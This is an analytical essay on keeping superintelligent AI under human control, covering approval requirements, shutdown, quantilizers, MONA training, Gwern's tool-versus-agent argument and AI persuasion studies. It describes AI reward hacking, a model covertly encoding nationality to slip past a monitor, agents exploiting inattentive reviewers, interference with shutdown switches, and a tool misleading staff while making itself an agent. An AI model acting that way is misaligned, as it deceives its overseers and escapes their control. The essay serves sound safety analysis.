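A superintelligence would be at C5, the same capability level as a system that runs one factory as well as a good human manager. At C5, the procedure permits any level from A1 to A5, depending on the risk.

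### Approving every action or only the irreversible ones

An approval requirement prevents any action that the reviewer would refuse, if the system has to ask before taking it. Safin and Balta distinguish two ways to decide when the system asks. A "checkpoint" is a fixed point in the work where the system always stops. With "escalation", the system stops when it judges that it can't or shouldn't continue alone. Escalation takes less of people's time, but it relies on the system to recognize its own limits and report them honestly.

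Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions and a person must approve each one. At 30 seconds per action, the review would take about 83 hours. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, about 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If only irreversible actions needed approval, the person would review about 80 at that rate, which would take 40 minutes. Alternatively, the person could spend the full 83 hours on those 80 and give each one more than an hour.

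This saving depends on knowing which actions are irreversible. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may struggle to tell which of its actions are consequential. The labels might, for example, miss 5% of the irreversible actions and wrongly flag 1% of the reversible ones.

| Approval rule | Approvals | Time at 30 seconds each | Irreversible actions without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 10,000 | 83 hours | 0 |
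| Approve irreversible actions, with perfect labels | 80 | 40 minutes | 0 |
| Approve irreversible actions, with the errors above | 175 | 88 minutes | 4 |

Four actions now go unreviewed, and more than half of the requests are false alarms. The table doesn't account for the reviewer's limited attention, which makes requiring approval for every action look safer than it is. Feng and colleagues warn that users who lose interest may approve requests without thinking, and that a misaligned agent could take advantage of this.

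Suppose that ten of the 80 irreversible actions are harmful. A reviewer facing 10,000 requests might catch only half of the harmful actions, so five get through. A reviewer facing 175 requests might catch 90% of the harmful actions they see. If the labels miss 5% of the harmful actions, about 1.5 get through on average, 0.5 unreviewed and 0.95 missed by the reviewer. With these invented rates, selective approval is safer and requires fewer reviews, and it remains safer until the labels miss about 44% of the harmful actions.

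A miss rate that high is possible because unfamiliar actions are more likely both to be mislabeled and to do harm. If a system labels its own actions, it might also mislabel the ones it predicts people would refuse. It is probably safest for people to label each tool in advance and to treat anything unfamiliar as irreversible.

Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, which depends on the tool and on how hard the action is to undo. A manager's approval, for example, doesn't make a payment easier to recover. But the same tool can take both reversible and irreversible actions, as one of their examples shows. A public body uses a system to sort incoming documents and email each one to the right department. They class the emails as reversible because a recipient can notice a misdirected document and correct the mistake. That is reasonable for an invoice, but if the document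 contains someone's medical details, the wrong people will already have read them by the time the mistake is corrected.

The public body could have had an expert approve every email. Its designers left out this checkpoint once the sorting was accurate enough, and the system now refers emails to an expert only when its confidence falls below a threshold. As a result, no expert checks the errors it makes when its confidence is above the threshold.

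Reversible actions can also add up to an irreversible result. The shipping company can easily restore one canceled booking. If the system cancels 500, none of which needs approval on its own, the carriers will sell the space to someone else. A limit on the number of cancellations per day would prevent this better than a rule about individual actions.

### Pausing, taking over and shutting down

People can also let a system act and intervene when they see a problem. In the scheme by Feng and colleagues, the user's role determines whether intervening means taking over the work, pausing it to request changes, or only using an emergency switch.

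Intervention limits how long harm continues, but it can't prevent the harm that happens before anyone notices. If a system takes ten actions a second and a supervisor needs two minutes to notice a problem and stop it, the system has already taken 1,200 actions. If 0.8% of those are irreversible, that is about ten actions nobody can undo. It is therefore better to require approval for irreversible actions and rely on pausing the system for the rest.

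Taking over from a system also requires people who can do its work. The shipping company's staff could stop a superintelligent system, but they might not understand the schedule it had built well enough to carry it out themselves. If the system has booked only half the ships a delivery needs, an immediate shutdown could also cause harm by leaving cargo on the dock. The company would need a plan for reaching a safe stopping point, and staff who still know how to operate without the system.

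A shutdown switch works only if the system does not interfere with it and all of the work stops when the system does. Work can continue after shutdown if the system has already given instructions to other programs or people. Feng and colleagues leave open how designers should build the switch and what monitoring would help users decide when to press it.

### Choosing a good action instead of the best one

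None of these limits stops a system from searching for the plan with the highest score, and that plan may be terrible if the score leaves something out. An AI scored on its stock market profits might choose a trade that crashes the market if the score doesn't penalize crashes.

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the "quantilizer" as a way to limit what a capable system carries out. The design, summarized in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human would be likely to take. It ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q (the top 10% if q = 0.1). An action that a human would almost never take remains unlikely, even if it has the highest score.

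Suppose a human is equally likely to take any of 1,000 actions. One is a disaster that causes 1 unit of harm and the rest cause none, so the expected harm of the human's choice is 0.001 units. Suppose also that a scoring error gives the disaster the highest score. A system that maximizes the score will choose it and cause 1 unit of harm. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses at random from the 100 highest-scoring actions, so its chance of disaster is 1 in 100 and its expected harm is 0.01 units.

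This is the worst possible result for that value of q. If D(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

If c(a) is the hidden cost of the action and is never negative, it follows that

expected cost = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. With q = 0.01, the limit in this example rises to 0.1, so stronger optimization weakens the guarantee. The method's main attraction is that the guarantee holds even if no one knows which action is the disaster.

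Quantilization requires a base distribution that is already fairly safe, and MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when decisions repeat. A 1% chance of disaster on each of 100 independent decisions gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster, compared with about 10% for the human in the example. A system could quantilize over whole plans instead of single actions, but someone would then have to supply a distribution of safe plans.

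Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee also depends on what the score omits. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the score may greatly overestimate an action's value but can underestimate it only by a limited amount. If the score may be wrong by any amount in either direction, only copying the demonstrated behavior gives a guarantee. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* argues that the second case is the better model of fully general autonomous work, because an action's effects can spread so far. If so, quantilizing's guarantee would not cover many of the uses people want a superintelligence for.

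Carey also tested the method on three simple simulations, using human demonstrations as the base. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but its score measured only how far it leaned forward. A system trained to maximize the score leaned over and fell. Quantilizers did better at the intended tasks than the maximizing systems in all three simulations. Compared with imitating the demonstrations, however, they did substantially better only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only simulation in which the mathematical guarantee applied.

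Developers already use a related method called "best-of-N", in which a model generates N answers and a scoring program picks the best. An answer's chance of being the final choice is at most N times its chance of being generated, so N plays a role similar to 1/q. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), earlier researchers found that results first improve as N increases and then get worse, because the method starts to favor answers that the program scores too highly.

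*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests softer selection on robot-control models. Softer selection spreads the choice over several high-scoring candidates out of 75. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Selection raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but the softest version lost most of that gain. No single setting was best for every kind of scoring error, so softer selection helped only modestly.

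### Training a system to plan only as far as people can follow

Another way to limit optimization is to change how far ahead a system learns to plan. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system takes a series of actions, and training favors whatever leads to the highest total reward. The system may learn "reward hacking", getting a high reward in a way its designers would not want. This is especially hard to detect if an early action that looks harmless makes the hacking possible later.

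Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose to train each action separately. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". An overseer predicts how useful the action will be later, and this prediction becomes part of the action's reward:

- Ordinary training maximizes the reward now plus all later rewards.
- MONA maximizes the reward now plus the overseer's approval now.

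A system trained with MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) can still learn to take useful steps in a long project, but only if the overseer can see why they are useful. Training does not reward it for preparing a trick that succeeds later. The overseer's approval is a score used during training, so the system could still run without anyone's permission after deployment.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model rated whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that bad code could pass. It got a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA model got a lower measured reward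 but wrote better code.

In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct answer, whereas the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", and an otherwise identical English teacher as having "very little disposable income". A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. When the researchers switched the nationalities, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's barely changed. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using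 nationality.

In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the ordinary model for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden code. They think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide its reasoning.

The third setting was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The system got 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The camera ended the game after it saw one box go in, but the system could block the camera with a box and then push in both. If pushing in one box took 10 steps and the trick took 25, for example, the totals would be 0.90 and 1.75. Systems trained to plan far enough ahead learned the trick, but the MONA system didn't. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the MONA system needed a longer planning horizon to do the task well, though at some horizons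 it still avoided the trick.

MONA stopped working when approval depended on results. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The system again learned to hide nationality in the summary, because doing so improved the copy's decisions. The overseer therefore has to judge whether an action seems like a good idea without seeing how it turns out. This lowers performance somewhat, because the system won't learn a brilliant strategy if the overseer can't recognize that it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, which baffled expert players at the time.

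MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as flattering the overseer. Each step has to be too small to cause unacceptable harm by itself, and nobody knows how small that would be for a superintelligence. A system might also have learned bad goals from some other part of its training. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, which they think people can monitor in simpler ways. Their results are encouraging but come from two-step tasks and a simple grid environment, and no human gave the approvals.

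*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) repeated the grid experiment with approval from a trained model instead of perfect approval. The best version never used the camera trick, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. These were small pilot runs, and Heath thinks the system had not learned the task well enough. A system can avoid reward hacking by doing very little, so an overseer's foresight has to be good enough to teach the task as well as to avoid rewarding tricks.

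## Does a less autonomous system do worse, and will people choose it?

If the shipping company makes its superintelligent system wait for approval, the work will be slower and possibly worse. The company may accept this for years if the difference is small, but if it is large, a competitor that drops the approvals could take its customers.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes the best-known argument that the difference will be large in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He compares tool AIs, which only inform people, with agent AIs, which act by themselves, and argues that agents will be both more profitable and more intelligent.

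### How much a human step slows the work

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when engineers speed up one part of a process and leave the rest alone. If people take up a share h of the original time and the AI's part becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

His example is a high-frequency trading program with a human overseer who accounts for half the delay in each decision. Here h is 0.5, so the process can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, even if the program takes no time.

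| People's share of the original time | Speed-up if the AI's part is 10 times faster | Speed-up if the AI's part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The human step also takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster. If it takes 10% of the time at first, removing it would make the process about 1.1 times as fast. Once the AI does its part ten times faster, removing the human step would make the process 2.1 times as fast, and once the AI is a hundred times faster, 12 times as fast. A company might therefore keep its reviewers for years with little loss of speed and then come under strong pressure to drop them, even though they work as quickly as before.

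The slowdown depends heavily on how often people have to step in. If an action takes the system one second and an approval takes 30, requiring approval only for the 0.8% of actions that appear irreversible makes the work 25 times faster than requiring it for every action.

The delay from human review also matters less where the rest of the work is slow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) points out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. If a drug trial takes two years, an extra day of human review lengthens it by about 0.1%. Trading and cyberdefense move much faster, so I expect Gwern's argument to apply there first.

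Amdahl's law describes how long one piece of work takes, but a person can supervise several at once. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic found that its agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. A faster model could shorten those sessions by at most about a fifth, while removing the waits would make them about five times as fast. But a waiting agent costs very little, and the employee can direct others in the meantime. By August 2026, employees' agents were working six times as many hours as the employees. The person's attention then limits how much work gets done. If each project needs two hours of it, one manager can oversee 20 projects in a 40-hour week, however fast the system is.

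Gwern also doubts that people would improve the results. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick.

Chess is a favorable case for autonomy because the program already has the right goal and a bad move can only lose a game. A manager who can veto a system's shipping plans doesn't have to come up with better ones. The veto is useful if it stops the occasional plan that the company would never want, even if it makes the average plan slightly worse.

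People also still contribute more to research than to chess. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had pursued an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Another Claude model judged the suggestions, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. A superintelligence would presumably do better than the researcher in most of these cases too, and Gwern's chess example would then fit research much better.

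### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern's second argument is that a system learns more and answers better if it can choose its own data, computation and experiments. This would matter even to a company with no competitors.

Suppose an engineer wants to know, to within about one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a seal fails. Testing at random temperatures would take roughly 1,000 tests. A system that picks each temperature based on the last result can test the midpoint, discard half the range and repeat, which takes about ten tests. Gwern cites a general result of this kind, that choosing the examples can reduce the number needed to reach an error rate ε from an amount proportional to 1/ε to one proportional to log(1/ε).

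But this saving comes from choosing the tests, and the system doesn't have to run them. It could print "test 500 degrees next" and wait for the engineer to run the test. It would still need only ten tests, but they would take longer.

Gwern uses "agent" broadly, for systems that make choices at any stage of their training or operation. Many of those choices don't require autonomy in the sense of acting without human involvement.

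| What the system chooses | Gwern's example | Can people keep the benefit while withholding autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Where to concentrate and how long to compute | Attention, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of an input | Yes, because this happens inside the model |
| What to learn from | Asking for the images it would learn most from | Yes, if people supply them |
| Its own design | Searching for better network structures | Mostly, but approving each design takes time |
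| What to do in an environment | AlphaGo playing against itself | Yes in a simulation, but only slowly in the real world |

AlphaGo is one of his best examples. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, partly because it explored positions that never appeared in the human games. A system with only those games to learn from could not have done this. But AlphaGo practiced inside a computer, and its developers could have used the finished program just to show moves to a student.

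A more troubling example comes from YouTube, which replaced a program that predicted the next video a user would watch with one trained by reinforcement learning. One of its developers called this the site's largest launch improvement in two years and said the new program could "lead the users toward a different state". The improvement came from accounting for how recommendations change people. Bengio and colleagues want to exclude this kind of learning from Scientist AI because it rewards a system for influencing the world.

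The intelligence argument therefore counts more heavily against a system without goals than against one that needs approval to act. The shipping company could train its system with every technique on Gwern's list and still require approval for bookings, whereas LawZero would have to give up some of them. It would hope to make up the loss with better theories and more computing power, but nobody has yet shown that it can.

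### Can an agent always match a tool?

Gwern also gives what he calls a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, and it can also act. It can therefore do better than the tool when acting helps, and otherwise perform as well by not acting.

In mathematical terms, a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and V(p) is how well a system performs when it follows policy p. If the tool's policies T are a subset of the agent's policies A, then

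max V(p) for p in A ≥ max V(p) for p in T

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. Training might not find the best policy in either set, and it has more policies to search through in the larger set. Gwern acknowledges that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and must look far enough ahead for exploration to pay off.

An agent can do worse than a tool with the same knowledge, as an invented example shows. Suppose the tool answers 60 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 40 hard ones with 50% accuracy, so it gets 74 right on average. The agent can also run an experiment before it answers. Experiments raise its accuracy on the hard questions to 90%, but mislead it on the easy ones and lower its accuracy there to 60%. If it experiments only on the hard questions, it gets 90 right on average. If it has learned to experiment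 every time, it gets 72 right, although it could have matched the tool by never experimenting.

The proof also assumes that V includes everything people care about. If V leaves something out, some of the agent's extra options may score well but do harm. The inequality still holds for V, but the owner may be worse off. People usually withhold permissions because they don't fully trust the score or the system's pursuit of it, and a proof about the highest score can't show that they are wrong.

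### Learning from prediction or from practice

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, gave a different reply to Gwern, disagreeing with him about where intelligence comes from. Barak accepts that agents are useful, that companies will build them and that they can sometimes work without people. He also doesn't claim that tools would bring the same economic benefits as agents.

Barak argued that the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a model to predict a very large amount of fixed data. He compared this predictive model to a forklift, to which developers add a small adapter that makes it a chatbot, a programmer or a stock trader. For systems like GPT-3.5, he put the predictive model's share of the computing at 99.9%. In his view, tools and agents would specialize, with most of the intelligence in a large model that has no goals and a small addition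 that directs it toward a task.

He gave the example that a model can't complete 3.6 trillion training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward each time. At one second per step, that would take about 114,000 years, but a million copies practicing in parallel could gather as much experience in six weeks. His point is therefore much stronger for drug trials, where each result takes months, than for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer almost at once.

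Developers have made the most progress with reinforcement learning in those subjects, where answers can be checked quickly. OpenAI released o1, a model trained this way to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported on R1-Zero, a predictor it had trained further by rewarding correct answers, without worked solutions to imitate. Its score on an American high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The further training used a small fraction of the computing that had gone into the predictor, so a light adapter, in Barak's terms, made a large difference to what the model could do.

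Reinforcement learning is no longer a light adapter either. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented the model as using about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for prediction. Barak's 99.9% figure is out of date for such a model. He still seems right that prediction has to come first, and even Gwern calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

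Both o1 and R1-Zero improved by writing out reasoning and having a program check the answers, without needing permission to act in the world. This is good evidence that practice raises capability, and also evidence that developers can get much of the benefit while a system only produces text.

Practice with tools is a harder case, because a system that learns by running code has to run it somewhere. At Anthropic, the lines of code each engineer added per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it for an engineer to copy. By the second quarter of 2026, the figure was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The models were also improving throughout, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from letting Claude run code.

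Anthropic also asked a group of Claude agents to work on the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing.

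The agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two people, and their result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The experiment still shows that agents can do impressive research. More importantly for Gwern's argument, though, it had no third group in which Claude proposed experiments and people ran them, so it does not show how much worse the agents would have done as tools.

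### How much autonomy people give Claude

People may not choose the best design. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents in use is the most detailed evidence about what they choose. The study used a sample of tool calls from thousands of customers, but the researchers saw each call in isolation. It also used data from Claude Code, where they could follow whole sessions, but Claude Code is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. Claude classified the records, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting them directly.

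About 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A human appeared to be involved in 73%. That figure is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. But some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

These figures support the view that autonomy will remain limited. Nearly three-quarters of calls seem to have involved a person, even though the models could already do a good deal alone. Anthropic calls this restraint a "deployment overhang", although the company also has a commercial reason to point it out. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and the chief executive of Microsoft likewise argue that models can do more than people ask of them.

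The changes over time support Gwern's view. Experienced users of Claude Code chose full automatic approval about twice as often as new ones, and the longest turns nearly doubled in length in about three months. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People seem to withhold autonomy at first and grant more as they see the system succeed.

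Some of this change may come from differences between users. People who dislike delegating to an AI may stop using it early, which would leave more trusting people in the experienced group. New users may also keep manual approval because they haven't changed the default. Experienced users interrupted more often, so many had probably moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in.

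Claude also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. It stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), and in 11% of cases it asked for approval. A person therefore remains involved partly because the model asks questions, and a developer could train a later model to ask fewer.

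The least reassuring result is that human involvement appeared to fall as tasks became more complex, from 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% for the most complex, such as finding unknown security flaws. If this pattern continues, people will provide the least supervision on the tasks where the system is hardest to understand. Anthropic suggests as possible reasons that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks.

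Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test the result before they use it. Lawyers and doctors may need as much expertise to check an answer as to produce it, so they could be slower to give up approvals. But each check could also take them more effort, which would be a reason to give up approvals sooner.

### When reviewers can't keep up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main version. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

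The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month to 44.3. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using it, and compared that with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. Some of their other methods gave much smaller effects, and developers chose when to start, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

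Human review did not grow nearly as fast as the code.

| | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | Baseline | 3.1 times the baseline |
| People acting as reviewers | Baseline | 1.5 times the baseline |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

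These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. If the company had started with 1,000 a month, about 110 would have had no human review. At 3,100 a month, about 990 would have had none, nine times as many. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers may have read the code they approved silently, but it's hard to believe that they examined twice as many changes with the same care.

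Code quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed about the same or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures can miss security flaws and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit what developers spent on it, so other firms may change more slowly.

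This case partly contradicts Gwern's prediction, because output doubled even though people still reviewed most of the changes. It also partly confirms the prediction, because the company kept up by letting work bypass its reviewers. Late in the study, it began to approve some changes automatically without first establishing that human review had become unnecessary. An approval requirement can weaken in this way without anyone deciding to give the AI more autonomy.

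Anthropic has met the same problem. *When AI builds itself* invokes Amdahl's law and describes human code review as a new bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. People had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is a useful addition to human review, but it would be a poor replacement because it would have missed the other two-thirds.

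### How much AI research Anthropic lets Claude lead

AI companies have a strong reason to automate their own research, because a faster laboratory can release better models sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how far it had automated its own. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The measure uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI, with levels from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level counted as "leads", the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

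More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a system at AL5 would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution with no human involved. People therefore still supervise the work in the 26%, so that figure is not the share of research that Claude does alone.

The method is fairly detailed but relies on Claude at every stage. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Those ratings might be too high or too low, and no outsider has checked them. The definition of AL4 also mixes what the AI can do with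 what people let it do. Still, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to come only from rating errors.

Anthropic's supervision of these agents is mostly automated as well. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Having a person spend 30 seconds approving each one would have taken about 52,000 full-time workers. Instead, an automated monitor checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people looked at about 50 of them. At this scale, the practical choice is between automated checks and far fewer agents.

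METR published an outside assessment on November 5, 2026, after studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that figure very uncertain. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

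The staff told METR that research advanced mainly through AI assistance, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. If they are right, a laboratory can roughly double its pace while people still direct the work, a much better result for limited autonomy than Gwern's argument suggests. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarized METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic therefore gives up little now by leaving those contributions to people, so its restraint is weak evidence of what it would do with a model that could make them better than its researchers.

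## Would a superintelligent system without autonomy be safe?

Suppose the shipping company keeps its approval requirements, whatever its competitors do. Its superintelligent system is less dangerous than it would be with full freedom, because the staff can refuse harmful actions. But the system can still do harm through the people who follow its advice, and it may not stay within its limits. Some of the dangers would remain even if it had no goals.

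### Harm through advice

A system that only answers questions affects the world whenever somebody acts on an answer. If it told the company that a carrier had a 30% chance of going bankrupt, the company might cancel its bookings, and other customers might hear of this and do the same. The carrier could then fail because of the forecast, even though the system made it honestly.

A worse possibility is that the system talks people into things they would otherwise reject. AI models can already out-persuade experts, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that also supported the study.

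In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

The AI models shifted opinion by about 13 points compared with the control group, more than any group of people did, even though the 56 human debaters included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

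| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

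The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A company could apply similar limits to its own system's advice. Those limits might not be enough for a superintelligence, which could presumably also choose better arguments.

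The effects also faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading is less reassuring when a company consults its system every day or a decision takes effect at once.

These models were trying to persuade because the researchers had instructed them to. A system without goals would have no reason to choose answers for their effects on people, and the safeguards in Scientist AI are meant to ensure that it doesn't. If they work, they would prevent deliberate manipulation. They would offer much less protection against honest mistakes, since people could find a mistaken answer just as convincing.

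### Plans that people can't check

An approval requirement protects people only if they can recognize a bad plan. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones.

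This is only indirect evidence about approvals. The participants were taking a paid survey, whereas a manager reviewing a fleet plan would have more time, more expertise and a reason to be careful. Nobody can test this directly yet, because that would require a system that plans better than every human.

Breaking a plan into steps that people can follow helps, but people who check each step separately can miss harm that comes from a combination of steps. If a plan has 200 steps and a manager needs 30 seconds to check each one, the manager can check them all in 100 minutes. But if the danger lies in two steps that look harmless separately, the manager would have to check 19,900 pairs, which would take about 166 hours at 30 seconds per pair. Larger combinations quickly become too numerous to check by hand.

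People can sometimes check work that they could not have produced. A completed sudoku is easy to verify, and a computer can check every line of a formal proof. A company could test a new schedule on one route before using it everywhere, or ask a separate system to look for flaws. These methods work best when success is easy to define and a trial shows what would happen at full scale, neither of which is true of a plan to change a country's tax system.

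The staff can also refuse any plan they don't understand. This is the most reliable answer to the objection, but the company gives up brilliant strategies that nobody can recognize as good, much as it does when training with MONA. Part of the added safety therefore comes from using less of the superintelligence's ability.

### A tool's best plan may be to make it an agent

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool could end up with autonomy just by answering well. Suppose the shipping company asks a tool AI for the best plan to double its deliveries with the resources it has. The best plan will use those resources as effectively as possible, and one of them is the AI itself, which is more capable than anyone on the staff. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as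 the AI gets smarter.

The plan might not openly call for turning the AI into an agent. It could be a complicated proposal that does this as a side effect, or involve copying the AI's software into an agent. It might also lead the staff to consult the AI constantly and always follow its advice, which Armstrong considers an indirect way of making it an agent. He adds that the AI might mislead people about this part of the plan, depending on the preferences its programmers have given it.

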